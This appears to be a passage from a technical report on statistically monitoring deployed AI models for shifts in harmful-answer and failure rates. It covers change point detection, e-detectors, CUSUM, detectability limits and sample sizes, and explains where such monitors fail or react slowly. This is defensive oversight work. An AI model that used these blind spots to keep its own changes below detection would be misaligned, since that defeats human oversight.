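*Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) describes the hazard rate as a sensitivity setting, since a larger one makes the method quicker to report a change. In the example its effect is large:

| Hazard rate | Probability of a change after release 4 | After release 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 81% |
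| 0.2 | 62% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 98% |

The result also depends on the prior on failure rates. With a hazard rate of 0.1, switching from the original prior to a uniform one, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, lowers the probability after the fourth release from 42% to 14%. The uniform prior puts most of its probability on rates such as 40% or 90%, so it gives 12 failures in 200 a low probability. Beta(10, 490) has the same 2% average as the original prior but puts more of its probability near that average, and it gives 18%. Beta(3, 47), for a developer who expects a failure rate of about 6%, gives 55%.

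With so few releases, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. They would matter less in a longer series, because evidence for a real shift would accumulate with each release, but a model family may never have that many releases.

The analyst could instead try to learn the hazard rate from the data. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010) developed an extension that does this in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems*. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) adopted it in preference to a gradient-based method that seemed to perform poorly when updated at every step. Neither method can help much here, because one change in four gaps between releases is compatible with any hazard rate from about 0.6% to 81%, by the usual 95% interval.

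The best argument for the method is that its assumptions are explicit. An analyst who compares five releases by eye also assumes something about how often models change, but nobody else can inspect that assumption. If the hazard rate is stated, a sceptical auditor can substitute another and recompute the result in seconds. The developer can also publish the factor of 6.4, which doesn't depend on the hazard rate, and let readers combine it with their own rates. The developer should fix the assumptions before the test, because choosing the hazard rate afterwards would allow them to get nearly any answer in the table.

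The explicit assumptions can also reflect known facts about a release. If the fourth release was a minor update, the developer might assign it a hazard rate of 0.02, and the posterior probability of a change would be 12%. If it was the first release to use a new training method, a hazard rate of 0.5 might be reasonable, and the probability would be 87%. Fearnhead and Liu note that the distribution of run lengths can easily be made to depend on when a run starts. There is no obvious way to include such information in a CUSUM with a single threshold.

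The assumed frequency of changes matters less to an analyst who only wants an alarm. Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026), in *Bagel*, hold the prior probability of a past change constant and set the alarm threshold by simulating data without a change. A higher prior probability then raises the threshold but doesn't change when the alarms come. If the prior also treats all past change dates as equally likely, their statistic resembles the one in the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. The prior on the size of the change can still affect when the alarms come, even after this calibration. A threshold of, say, 95% also doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate, so anyone who needs to state the time to false alarm has to calibrate the threshold by simulation.

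### A current rate for a risk model

A risk model multiplies a failure rate by the expected number of requests. After an alarm, the analyst still has to choose whether to estimate that rate from all the data or only from the data since the suspected change. Either way, the estimate doesn't account for the chance that the choice was wrong.

The analyst can avoid this choice by estimating the rate separately for each possible run and averaging the estimates, weighted by the run-length probabilities. In the example, this gives a current rate of 5.2%, compared with 3.6% for all five releases pooled. Over a million similar requests, the difference would be about 16,000 expected failures.

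The weighted average also works for the probability that the rate is above a limit. Sorba and Geissler (2021), in *Online inference for multiple changepoints and risk assessment*, derived the general formula for use with investment strategies:

P(rate above limit) = Σ P(current run began at j) × P(rate above limit, given the data since j).

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 5%. If the developer pools all five releases, the probability that the current rate exceeds the limit is about 1%. If the developer is certain that the rate changed at the fourth release, the probability is about 68%. The average over the three possible runs is about 55%. This figure is more useful than the other two because the developer does not know whether the rate changed.

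A forecast can also allow for future changes. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes forecasts averaged over run lengths as robust to change-points. For a sixth release, the analyst would give 90% of the weight to the current rate and 10% to a new run, which starts from the prior average of 2%. This gives a forecast of 4.8%.

This last step shows a weakness in the statistical model, which treats a changed release's rate as a fresh draw from the prior, unrelated to the previous release's rate. A developer whose model has just got worse has little reason to expect the next change to bring the rate back to 2%. Yang and colleagues let the rate after a change depend on the rate before it, but their method allows only one change at a time. The prior for new runs should at least reflect how earlier releases from the same developer behaved after real changes.

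### When the model of the data is wrong

The recursion treats a surprising result as either chance variation within the current run or the start of a new run. If the data vary for some other reason, the algorithm will tend to report changes that did not happen. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) warn in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* that most reported change-points can be mild irregularities in the data.

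For AI tests, the most likely cause is overdispersion, which is more variation in counts than independent answers at a constant rate would produce. Correlated answers cause it, and they distort this method's results as they do a CUSUM's. Suppose the 200 answers in the example carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. The equivalent counts are 2, 2, 2 and 6 failures in 100, and the probability of a change after the fourth release falls from 42% to 15%. Accounting for overdispersion can therefore matter as much as the choice of hazard rate.

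A related problem is that outliers can cause the standard method to report false changes. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, tested it on magnetic-resonance measurements from drilling a well, a common benchmark with many isolated extreme values. Declaring a change whenever the most likely run length was zero produced 145 changes, over 90% of them false. A more careful rule, based on the most probable division of the whole series, still labelled eight outliers as changes.

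They found that a distribution with heavier tails barely helps, because it makes an extreme value more probable under both the current run and a new run, so the ratio between the two hardly changes. They instead changed the updating rule so that an observation's influence grows with its distance from the model's prediction up to a point, then shrinks. For linear regression models, they proved that suitable settings prevent any single outlier from making a change more likely than not. The robust version mislabelled no outliers in the drilling data.

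Knoblauch and colleagues' robust method relies on approximations that take time to compute. Altamirano and colleagues developed a different robust rule with exact updates, which ran about ten times faster. They tested it on ten simulated series of 600 observations, each with six changes and 2% outliers. Of the changes it reported, 91% were real, compared with 60% for the standard method. It found slightly more of the real changes (88% against 83%), but its average delay was 1.6 observations, compared with 1.1. The rule uses derivatives of the probability density, so it suits continuous scores but not counts of failures. Knoblauch and colleagues say their slower method also extends to counts.

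Robustness can help or hurt in safety work. If a safety filter fails for an hour, a robust method can keep that hour from distorting the estimated rate for the rest of the month, though someone should still investigate the failure. In a series of releases, each release is one observation, so a method that never lets a single observation establish a change would have to wait for a second bad release, even if the first failed on 150 of the 200 prompts. Modelling the overdispersion directly seems better for releases.

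Gradual drift and returns to an earlier state also need different models. A series of constant runs can only approximate drift as many small jumps. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) places many methods for changing data in a single framework and adds a robust version of the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity that moves over time. A return to an earlier state can occur, for example, when a developer withdraws a faulty update and restores the old version. The standard algorithm then starts again from the prior, although the developer may have months of data on the restored model. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) addresses this with a model that can recognize and reuse earlier regimes.

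### Speed

The number of possible run lengths grows with every observation, so the exact algorithm gets slower as the series gets longer. This doesn't matter for five releases, but it could matter to a developer who wants to update the probabilities after every answer from a deployed model.

The usual solution is pruning. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely run lengths once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001, while Altamirano and colleagues keep only the 50 most likely. Pruning risks discarding a run length that looks unlikely now but could later become the best explanation.

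Yang and colleagues instead merge neighbouring change dates that imply similar rates after the change. The amount of computation per observation stays constant, and every date keeps some probability. In one of their simulations, with a limit of 50 candidates, pruning delayed detection from an average of 282 observations to 306, while merging caused no extra delay. The methods differed more in dating the change. Each produced a list of dates that was 95% likely to include the change, and the list from merging overlapped with the exact list by 90% on average, compared with 14% for pruning. A developer would need an accurate list to trace a rise in failures to a particular update.

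They also ran the method on a week of traffic to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, monitoring the average length of responses to coding requests in five-minute intervals. It flagged three changes. Two alarms came 35 and 100 minutes after the estimated time of the change, but the other took about 23 hours because it involved a shift in the daily pattern, which only became clear over most of a day. The changes match visible shifts in the data, but there is no independent record of what happened. The published method assumes normally distributed noise, so a developer would have to adapt it before using it to monitor rare failures on pass-or-fail tests.

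## Theory: tests that can be checked after every observation

An analyst who would rather not choose a prior or a hazard rate can use an anytime-valid test, which allows unlimited checking as new results arrive. Repeating an ordinary significance test after each new result causes far too many false alarms. Anytime-valid tests need fewer assumptions about the data than CUSUM does, although the assumptions they keep can fail badly in practice.

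### Why repeated testing misleads

A 5% test gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the analyst runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. Each further look as the data grow adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten tests on separate data would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, but ten looks at the same growing data raise the rate less because they overlap. The statistician Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten such looks raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. With 100 looks, Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, got false positives in 37.6% of simulated studies. If the data never run out, the false-alarm rate can reach 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, points out. The gap between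 the observed and expected rates, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed cutoff.

McPherson also found that a cutoff of 1.07% at each of the ten looks brings the overall rate back to 5%. That works only if the analyst knows the number of looks in advance, and a developer monitoring a deployed model usually doesn't. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that scientific articles rarely report this kind of peeking and that it is hard to detect from the data alone. An auditor who reads that a safety metric shifted with p = 0.04 should therefore ask how many times the developer checked the data.

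### Testing by betting

Suppose a developer claims that at most 1% of a model's answers are harmful. A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, answer by answer, that the rate has risen to 2%. A harmful answer multiplies the wealth by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and a safe one multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.990. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the sceptic loses money on average. CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these multipliers, which are likelihood ratios.

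The false-alarm guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If the developer's claim is true, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, imagine many sceptics who each start with 1 and stop betting as soon as they have 20. Fair bets can't raise their average wealth above 1, whatever rule they use for stopping. If more than 5% of them reached 20, the average would be above 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm at 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the developer checks. A wealth process whose average stays at or below 1 under every stopping rule is called an e-process.

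In this example, five harmful answers among the first 51 would raise the alarm, since 2⁵ × 0.990⁴⁶ is about 20.1. If the fifth came one answer later, the wealth would be 19.9 and the sceptic would continue. The 5% limit is slightly conservative. A harmful answer doubles the wealth, so the wealth at the alarm is between 20 and 40, and the true false-alarm probability is between 2.5% and 5%. The e-process in Patra and Jha's simulation gave false positives in 2.2% of studies.

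The answers don't have to be independent. It is enough that each one has at most a 1% chance of being harmful, given all the earlier answers. The sceptic also doesn't need to know how the data are distributed. For scores between 0 and 1, such as a judge's severity ratings, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, use the multiplier

1 + λ(x/m − 1),

where x is the score, m is the highest average score the baseline allows, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If m is 0.01 and λ is 0.0101, a score of 1 doubles the wealth and a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.990, as before. A score of 0.5 multiplies it by 1.49. A standard CUSUM would need the full distribution of severity scores both before and after the change.

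The sceptic can change λ from one answer to the next, provided they set it before seeing the answer. They can also divide the initial wealth among bets on several rates and add up the results. Shin and colleagues warn that waiting to see which bet did best and keeping only that one generally voids the guarantee.

### Restarting the bets

A single bet is slow to detect a late change, as a CUSUM would be without its reset at zero. The table below shows the bet on 2% for the eight checkpoints from the CUSUM example, in which the harmful-answer rate rises from 1% to 2% after the third checkpoint.

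| Checkpoint | Harmful answers in 500 | Wealth from a single bet | Total from restarted bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.07 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.94 | 85 |
| 6 | 8 | 1.6 | 149 |
| 7 | 11 | 23 | 2,143 |
| 8 | 11 | 333 | 30,652 |

The single bet lost 98% of its money while the model was safe. The remaining money then had to grow about a thousandfold to reach 20, which took until the seventh checkpoint.

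An e-detector, which Shin and colleagues introduced, avoids this by starting a new bet at every step. They describe a sceptic who receives "one extra dollar every day" and bets it on a change from that day onwards. If Lₜ is the multiplier at step t, the total wealth follows a one-line rule:

Mₜ = Lₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0.

With likelihood ratios as multipliers, this is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure.

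By step t the sceptic has received t dollars, and if nothing has changed, fair bets can't turn them into more than t dollars on average. An alarm at threshold A requires at least A dollars, so the average time to a false alarm is at least A steps. Each step in the table is a checkpoint, so a threshold of 20 guarantees an average of at least 20 checkpoints, or 10,000 answers, before a false alarm. With this threshold, the alarm comes at the fifth checkpoint, the second after the change. The earlier CUSUM alarmed only at the eighth because its threshold allowed for a new start at every answer. With a threshold suited to checkpoints, it would also have alarmed at the fifth.

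If the developer updates after every answer, adding up the bets gives close to the intended false-alarm rate without a simulation. At a threshold of 10,000 (9.21 on CUSUM's log scale), the true average time to a false alarm is between 10,000 and about 20,000 answers, compared with 4 million for CUSUM. This is because, with exactly fair bets, the average total at the alarm equals the average number of answers up to that point, and a single harmful answer can only about double the total. Shin and colleagues recommend the total over CUSUM's maximum when no simulated threshold is available, because at the same threshold the total never alarms later.

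### Average time to a false alarm, or no false alarm at all

Ville's inequality limits the probability that a single bet ever raises a false alarm. An e-detector's guarantee is weaker because it limits only how often false alarms occur, and a detector that runs long enough will usually raise one.

A method can also have a long average time to false alarm and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a method that alarms immediately 90% of the time and otherwise waits 100,000 steps has an average time to false alarm of 10,000 steps. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) explains that e-detectors rule out this behaviour, because an e-detector with threshold A has at most an m/A probability of a false alarm within the first m steps. With a threshold of 1,000, a developer who makes 50 monthly checks, or about four years of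 checks, has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in that time.

An e-detector can also meet the stricter limit if the sceptic's starting stakes add up to no more than 1 over the whole series. If the stakes shrink steadily, the bet that starts at the 10,000th answer can begin with at most 1/10,000. Making up for such a small stake takes about 2,350 further answers if the rate rises from 1% to 2%. This delay grows without limit as the change comes later in the series.

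The stricter limit suits a question asked once, such as whether a new version behaves worse than the old one. The test for behavioural shift by Richter and colleagues is of this type. For a service that runs indefinitely, time to false alarm is usually the better choice, because an occasional false alarm does less harm than an ever-growing delay in detection.

### Which changes can be detected

Some changes cannot be detected by any method. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, gives the exact condition under which a change is detectable when observations are independent and all follow one distribution before the change and another after it. A method counts as successful if its false-alarm probability within n steps is at most n/A, its average time to false alarm is at least A, and its worst-case delay becomes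 negligible relative to A as A grows.

Such a method exists if and only if there is a numbered list, possibly infinite, of tests that each use a finite number of observations and together cover every change of interest. One test might be "at least 12 of 500 answers are harmful". For each possible changed process, at least one test must be more likely to give a positive result than it is under any allowed baseline. If the list exists, an e-detector can achieve a delay that grows only with the logarithm of A. The same condition determines whether a sequential test can be certain to detect a difference eventually while keeping its false-alarm probability below a limit.

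Suppose the baseline allows any harmful-answer rate up to 1%. There are three possible situations:

- **One delay limit covers every change.** This is the case if the developer cares only about rises to 1.5% or more. By the first-order formula, a rise to 1.5% takes about 8,400 answers to detect with a threshold of 10,000, and larger rises take fewer.
- **Every change is detectable, but no single limit covers them all.** This is the case if any rate above 1% counts as a change. A rise to 1.01% would take about 18 million answers.
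- **Detection is impossible.** A rise from 0.4% to 0.9% is an example, because the baseline already counts 0.9% as normal.

The last case matters in practice because a developer might set a generous limit to avoid false alarms and then be unable to detect a model becoming more than twice as harmful. Ramdas's theorem also doesn't cover dependent observations, which are common in live traffic.

### The cost compared with CUSUM

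If the simple model behind CUSUM is right, an e-detector that relies on weaker assumptions will usually take longer to detect a change. Shin and colleagues measured the difference in 5,000 simulations of pass-or-fail data in which the rate rose from 50% to 60%, with a target of 500 observations between false alarms. CUSUM used the true new rate and an exact threshold found by simulation, and its worst average delay was 91 observations. The e-detector used only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, and a threshold derived from theory. Its worst average delay fell between CUSUM's and the 124 observations of the generalized likelihood ratio, which also used a simulated threshold. The e-detector was faster than CUSUM when the change occurred near the 500th observation.

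Dividing the stake delays detection more for rare harms, because each answer provides little evidence. A developer who divides it equally among five possible new rates, one of them 2%, could need up to about 410 more answers to detect a rise from 1% to 2% than one who bets everything on 2%. For comparison, a CUSUM designed for 2% with a simulated threshold takes about 670 answers in total to detect that rise.

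The baseline is often uncertain as well, but Saha and Ramdas's detector doesn't need one. It calculates the total wealth against every possible constant rate and raises an alarm only when the smallest of these totals passes the threshold, which means no single rate explains the whole series. It can't detect a change at the very start, because the series then looks like one with a different constant rate.

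*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the baseline from a calibration set collected before monitoring starts. Its sceptic can revise its guess about what has changed as text or images arrive, for example by using a language model to propose concepts to watch. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, this method detected shifts faster than fixed measures did at the same false-alarm level. But the guarantee is approximate, and becomes exact only in the limit of a large calibration set. In the paper's experiments 30 examples were enough, but that may not carry over to rare harms. If 1% of answers are harmful, about three quarters of calibration sets of 30 would contain no harmful answers.

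### When the guarantee's premise fails

The main criticism of anytime-valid monitoring is that its bets are fair only under an assumption that real data often violate. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, monitored the errors of forecasting models on five data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic. Their monitor ranked each new error against the previous 250 and bet that the ranks were not evenly spread. With a 5% limit on false alarms, at most about 7 of the 135 runs would be expected to raise an alarm, but all 135 did. E-detectors given the same ranks also raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000. With a threshold of 10,000, the median run had 320 alarms, compared with an expected 1.3 to 5.2.

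The scores violated the premise of exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the scores is equally probable. Each forecast covered 96 time steps and shared 95 of them with the next, so neighbouring errors tended to be similar. Each alarm also made the forecasts adapt faster, which changed the errors that the monitor received next.

Han and Qu ran two controls to find the cause. The same monitoring code alarmed in at most 1 of 60 runs on independent artificial scores, so the code was sound. The complete system alarmed in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. Some of the 135 alarms on the real streams may have been correct, because those streams may have contained real changes. But the second control shows that the system could break the premise even without drift in the data. It doesn't identify which part of the system was responsible.

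They recommend that anyone who claims an anytime-valid guarantee also publish the number of alarms on clean data, a test of the deployed system on data with no change, and checks for dependence between scores. They also argue that a monitor's response to an alarm needs to do limited damage when the alarm is false. In their own system, the response to repeated alarms made one spike in the weather errors about 12 times larger.

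Safety monitoring can fail in the same way. Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models because users adapt to earlier responses and tools create feedback loops. The bet on pass-or-fail answers doesn't need exchangeability, but it needs each answer's risk, given the answers before it, to stay within the limit. Suppose a tester repeats a question that has just produced a harmful answer, and the model fails on it 90% of the time. The average multiplier for the next answer is then 1.9 instead of 1, and a few repeats can raise an alarm about a model that hasn't changed. Red-teamers who keep trying variants of a successful jailbreak would have the same effect. A dashboard that feeds a seven-day average into the test every day would too, since consecutive values share six days of data.

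A tester with a fixed set of questions can prevent this by drawing each question at random, with replacement. As long as the model stays the same, every answer then has the same chance of being harmful, whatever the earlier results were. A developer can't randomize live traffic this way, so they should follow Han and Qu's advice and run the whole monitoring system on a model whose weights and settings are frozen. Sixty such runs of a 5% test should produce about three false alarms at most. The developer should not shuffle the scores, because shuffling makes any data exchangeable and would hide the problem. The runs should include the judge, since drift in its standards can set off alarms even when the model hasn't changed.

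## Calculation: how much data a real shift requires

A developer who compares two versions needs about 690 answers from each to detect a rise in the harmful-answer rate from 10% to 15%. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 from each, and a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,000. The table compares these figures with the average detection delay of a CUSUM set to give one false alarm per 10,000 answers on average. All the figures are approximate and assume independent answers, which real tests seldom provide.

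| Change in harmful-answer rate | One comparison: answers per version | CUSUM delay: first-order rule | CUSUM delay: tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 690 | 750 | 310 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 2,350 | 670 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 23,800 | 2,400 |

### Comparing two versions once

The figures for a single comparison come from a standard formula for two proportions, which *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends as a straightforward approximation:

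n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of answers from each version, p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, and p̄ is their average. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting both directions, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift. For rates of 1% and 2%, the bracket comes to 0.481. Its square is 0.232, and dividing that by the squared difference in rates, 0.01², gives about 2,300 answers from each version.

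For rare harms, the number of harmful answers matters more for detecting a shift than the total number of answers. Detecting a doubling takes about 23 harmful answers from the old version and 46 from the new one, whether the old rate is 1% or 0.1%. At 0.1%, the developer has to collect ten times as many answers as at 1% to get that many harmful ones.

A halving is harder to detect than a doubling from the same baseline, because the gap is smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per version. Kaur also calculates the chance that each of eight public test sets would detect such a fall, using a more lenient one-sided test. The chance ranges from 15% for the smallest set (250 prompts) to 59% for the largest (2,100 prompts), and is 23% for the widely used AdvBench (520 prompts). These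 figures depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed rates, so they don't rank the test sets by quality.

The same formula gives the minimum detectable shift, the smallest change that a given design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of tool-using AI agents, had about 252 answers per model and condition, which gave it a minimum detectable shift of 10 to 13 percentage points. The effects it reported were larger, at 21 to 57 points. A study of the same size would probably miss a tripling from 1% to 3%.

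Checking one version against a fixed limit takes less data. If 299 independent answers include no harmful ones, the developer can rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. But a model with a true rate of 0.4% has only a 30% chance of giving 299 answers with no harmful ones, so even an acceptable model will often need a longer test.

### Monitoring continuously

The first-order delays in the table are calculated with the rule derived earlier, delay ≈ log(time to false alarm)/D(f₁‖f₀), where the KL divergence D is the average evidence per answer.

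A richer signal can make detection much faster. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same rule to detect when a model starts making things up partway through an answer. It estimates that its 33 features supply about 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or part of a word). That is roughly 900 times the 0.0039 units that each pass-or-fail answer supplies when the rate rises from 1% to 2%. If one false alarm per 100 tokens is allowed, the shortest possible average delay is about 1.3 tokens.

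Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give the rule as a limit that holds as false alarms become very rare. It clearly fails in the table's last row, where the predicted delay of 23,800 answers is longer than the 10,000 answers between false alarms. The tuned column uses the lower threshold that really does give about 10,000 answers between false alarms, found with an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

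delay ≈ (b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ) / D(f₁‖f₀), where b solves eᵇ − b − 1 = γ D(f₀‖f₁),

and γ is the time to false alarm. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, show how to calculate the averages exactly by solving integral equations. Their version assumes continuous data, so simulation is easier for pass-or-fail answers.

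The chart in the last row detects a doubling after 2,400 answers, but its alarms are weak evidence. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 answers contain only about ten harmful ones, so the chart would raise an alarm about once every ten harmful answers even if nothing had changed. After a doubling, it would raise one about once every five. If the developer allows only one false alarm per million answers, the delay rises to about 12,000 answers.

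The tuned CUSUM also needs fewer answers than the single comparison because its guarantee is weaker. Its figure is the average number of answers between the shift and its detection, whereas the comparison's figure is the fixed sample needed for an 80% chance of detection. The CUSUM also assumes that the developer already knows the old rate exactly. With that knowledge, a single comparison of 1% and 2% would need only about 980 answers, all from the new version.

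### Incidents

Suppose a service normally has one incident a month, the rate doubles to two, and the team accepts one false alarm a decade. For Poisson counts, the evidence per month is

r₁ log(r₁/r₀) − (r₁ − r₀) = 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386.

A decade has 120 months, so the first-order delay is log(120)/0.386, or about 12 months. By then the service would have had about 25 incidents, half of them because of the change. A tuned threshold reduces the average delay to about seven months, which is still a long time to leave a model in service after its incident rate has doubled.

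The delay falls quickly if the change is larger or the service is busier. By the first-order rule, a rise from one incident a month to four takes under two months to detect. A doubling from ten incidents a month to twenty, in a service with ten times the use, takes just over five weeks. A large developer may therefore learn of a doubling within weeks, while a small one with an identical model learns of it only after a year.

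Overdispersion lengthens the delay. If each underlying failure typically produces two reports, there are half as many independent events, and the first-order delay doubles to about two years.

### Noise that more answers cannot remove

A fuller formula for the variance of a measured rate allows for correlated answers and for changes in the test between versions:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] + τ²,

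where m is the number of paraphrases of each question, ρ is the correlation between answers to paraphrases of the same question, and τ is the standard deviation of errors that affect a whole version's test, such as those from new prompts or new test software.

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, which survey statisticians use for samples drawn in clusters. With ten paraphrases per question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the developer would need about 12,700 answers per version instead of 2,300 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Writing 2,300 unrelated questions might take less work.

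Qiu (2026) tested whether such calculations predict the noise in real evaluations in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. In one test, 100 maths problems came from either 100 templates or 10. The simple design effect, estimated from pilot data on other questions, predicted that the standard deviation of the score would be 2.77 times as large with 10 templates. The measured ratio was 3.52. A version that also allowed for the limited number of available templates predicted 3.49. The simple formula is therefore good enough for a rough plan, but it can understate how much noise is added by relying on a few sources.

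Repeating each question helps only if the model's answers vary from run to run. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a test of 198 questions whose difficulty (the chance of a correct answer) is spread evenly from 0 to 1. By Miller's formula, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the minimum detectable shift from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 because he uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference in difficulty, but his stated assumptions imply 1/12.) Answers to real questions often vary less. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that on about 80% of coding problems, models either passed all five runs or failed all five. For the median model, unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%.

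The term τ² doesn't shrink at all as n grows. Each version has its own error of this kind, so with unlimited answers the minimum detectable shift between two versions is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √2 × τ, or about 4τ.

If τ is 2 percentage points, the minimum is about 8 points. At a harmful-answer rate of about 10%, the developer could detect a shift of 8.8 points with 1,000 answers per version and one of 8.0 points with 10,000, so the extra 9,000 answers would hardly help.

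Even a small τ can greatly increase the number of answers needed to detect a change in a rare harm. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes 2,300 answers if τ is zero, about 6,200 if it is 0.2 percentage points, and over 100,000 if it is 0.25. At 0.26, no number of answers is enough.

Developers can estimate the noise between runs by repeating a whole test on an unchanged model. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count objects in pictures, did this three times for each of 18 combinations of model and condition and found a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 points. From this it derived a minimum gap of 1.93 points for calling two single runs different. This rule would detect a true difference of 1.93 points only about half the time, and the difference would have to be about 2.8 points for 80% power. With three runs of only one combination, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard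 deviation would have run from about half to about six times the estimate. Such repeats also miss errors that arise only when the developer revises the test.

A long series can average out errors that vary independently from one checkpoint to the next. With a τ of 2 points, one comparison would detect a 2-point shift only about 11% of the time. A CUSUM that treats each checkpoint as one observation would take about nine checkpoints on average to detect the same shift, with one false alarm per hundred. It can't distinguish a permanent change in the test software from a permanent change in the model.

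### Ways to need less data

Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed, because part of the noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test. For pass-or-fail answers, the required number depends mainly on how often the two versions get different results on the same question. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of questions, the new one fails on 2%, and four fifths of the old failures persist. The results then differ on 1.4% of questions, compared with about 3% if the failures were unrelated, so the developer needs about 1,100 questions instead of 2,300. The reduction is smaller if an update fixes many old failures while introducing new ones.

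Retesting the old version alongside the new one reduces τ because both tests then use the same prompts, judge and software. Any error that affects both versions equally cancels out in the comparison. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the 8-point minimum falls to 2.5 points. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in its September card. Developers and auditors should keep the old version available after its successor is released so that they can retest it.

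Developers can also average over the conditions that cause the error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) splits the variance into parts for questions, prompt wordings, judges and their interactions, and divides each part by the number of times the design samples it. For a safety test with 141 items, using three prompt wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. A small pilot is worthwhile because it can show where the noise comes from before the developer pays for more answers.

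An AI judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. The developer has the judge score every answer, has people label a random subset, and uses that subset to correct the judge's average error. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. With unlimited judge scores and the best weighting of those scores, comparing harmful-answer rates of 1% and 2% would require about 1,100 human labels per version instead of 2,300. People have to label answers from both versions because the judge may make different errors on each.

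For live monitoring, the developer can also choose when to buy labels. If people check a fixed 1% of traffic, the 2,350 labels in the table take 235,000 requests to collect. A rule that labels heavily once something looks wrong could be much faster. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that a rule guided only by past labels has a worst-case delay of at least about

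log A/D + 1/b,

where A sets how rare false alarms are and b is the share of cases that the rule labels in normal times. The added 1/b is the wait for the next label, 100 requests if b is 1%. Nobody has shown that a rule can reach this limit. In Cao's simulations, the fastest label-only rules had an extra delay 33 to 39 times as long as 1/b.

Cao also tested a rule that starts labelling when the inputs, which can be observed without using any of the label budget, begin to look different. In the simulations, its delay stayed near 1,300 rounds as labels became scarcer, while the fastest label-only rule's delay rose from 4,692 to 20,601. On two prediction tasks with US census data, label-only rules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as this rule. But it labelled nearly every input after a harmless change in the inputs, and it often missed a rise in risk when the inputs didn't change. At the smallest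 label budget on one task, it missed all 500 such rises within 200,000 rounds. Adding a label-only fallback reduced the number missed to 49. A developer of language models would probably need the fallback too, because an update to the model can make it more dangerous without changing what users ask.

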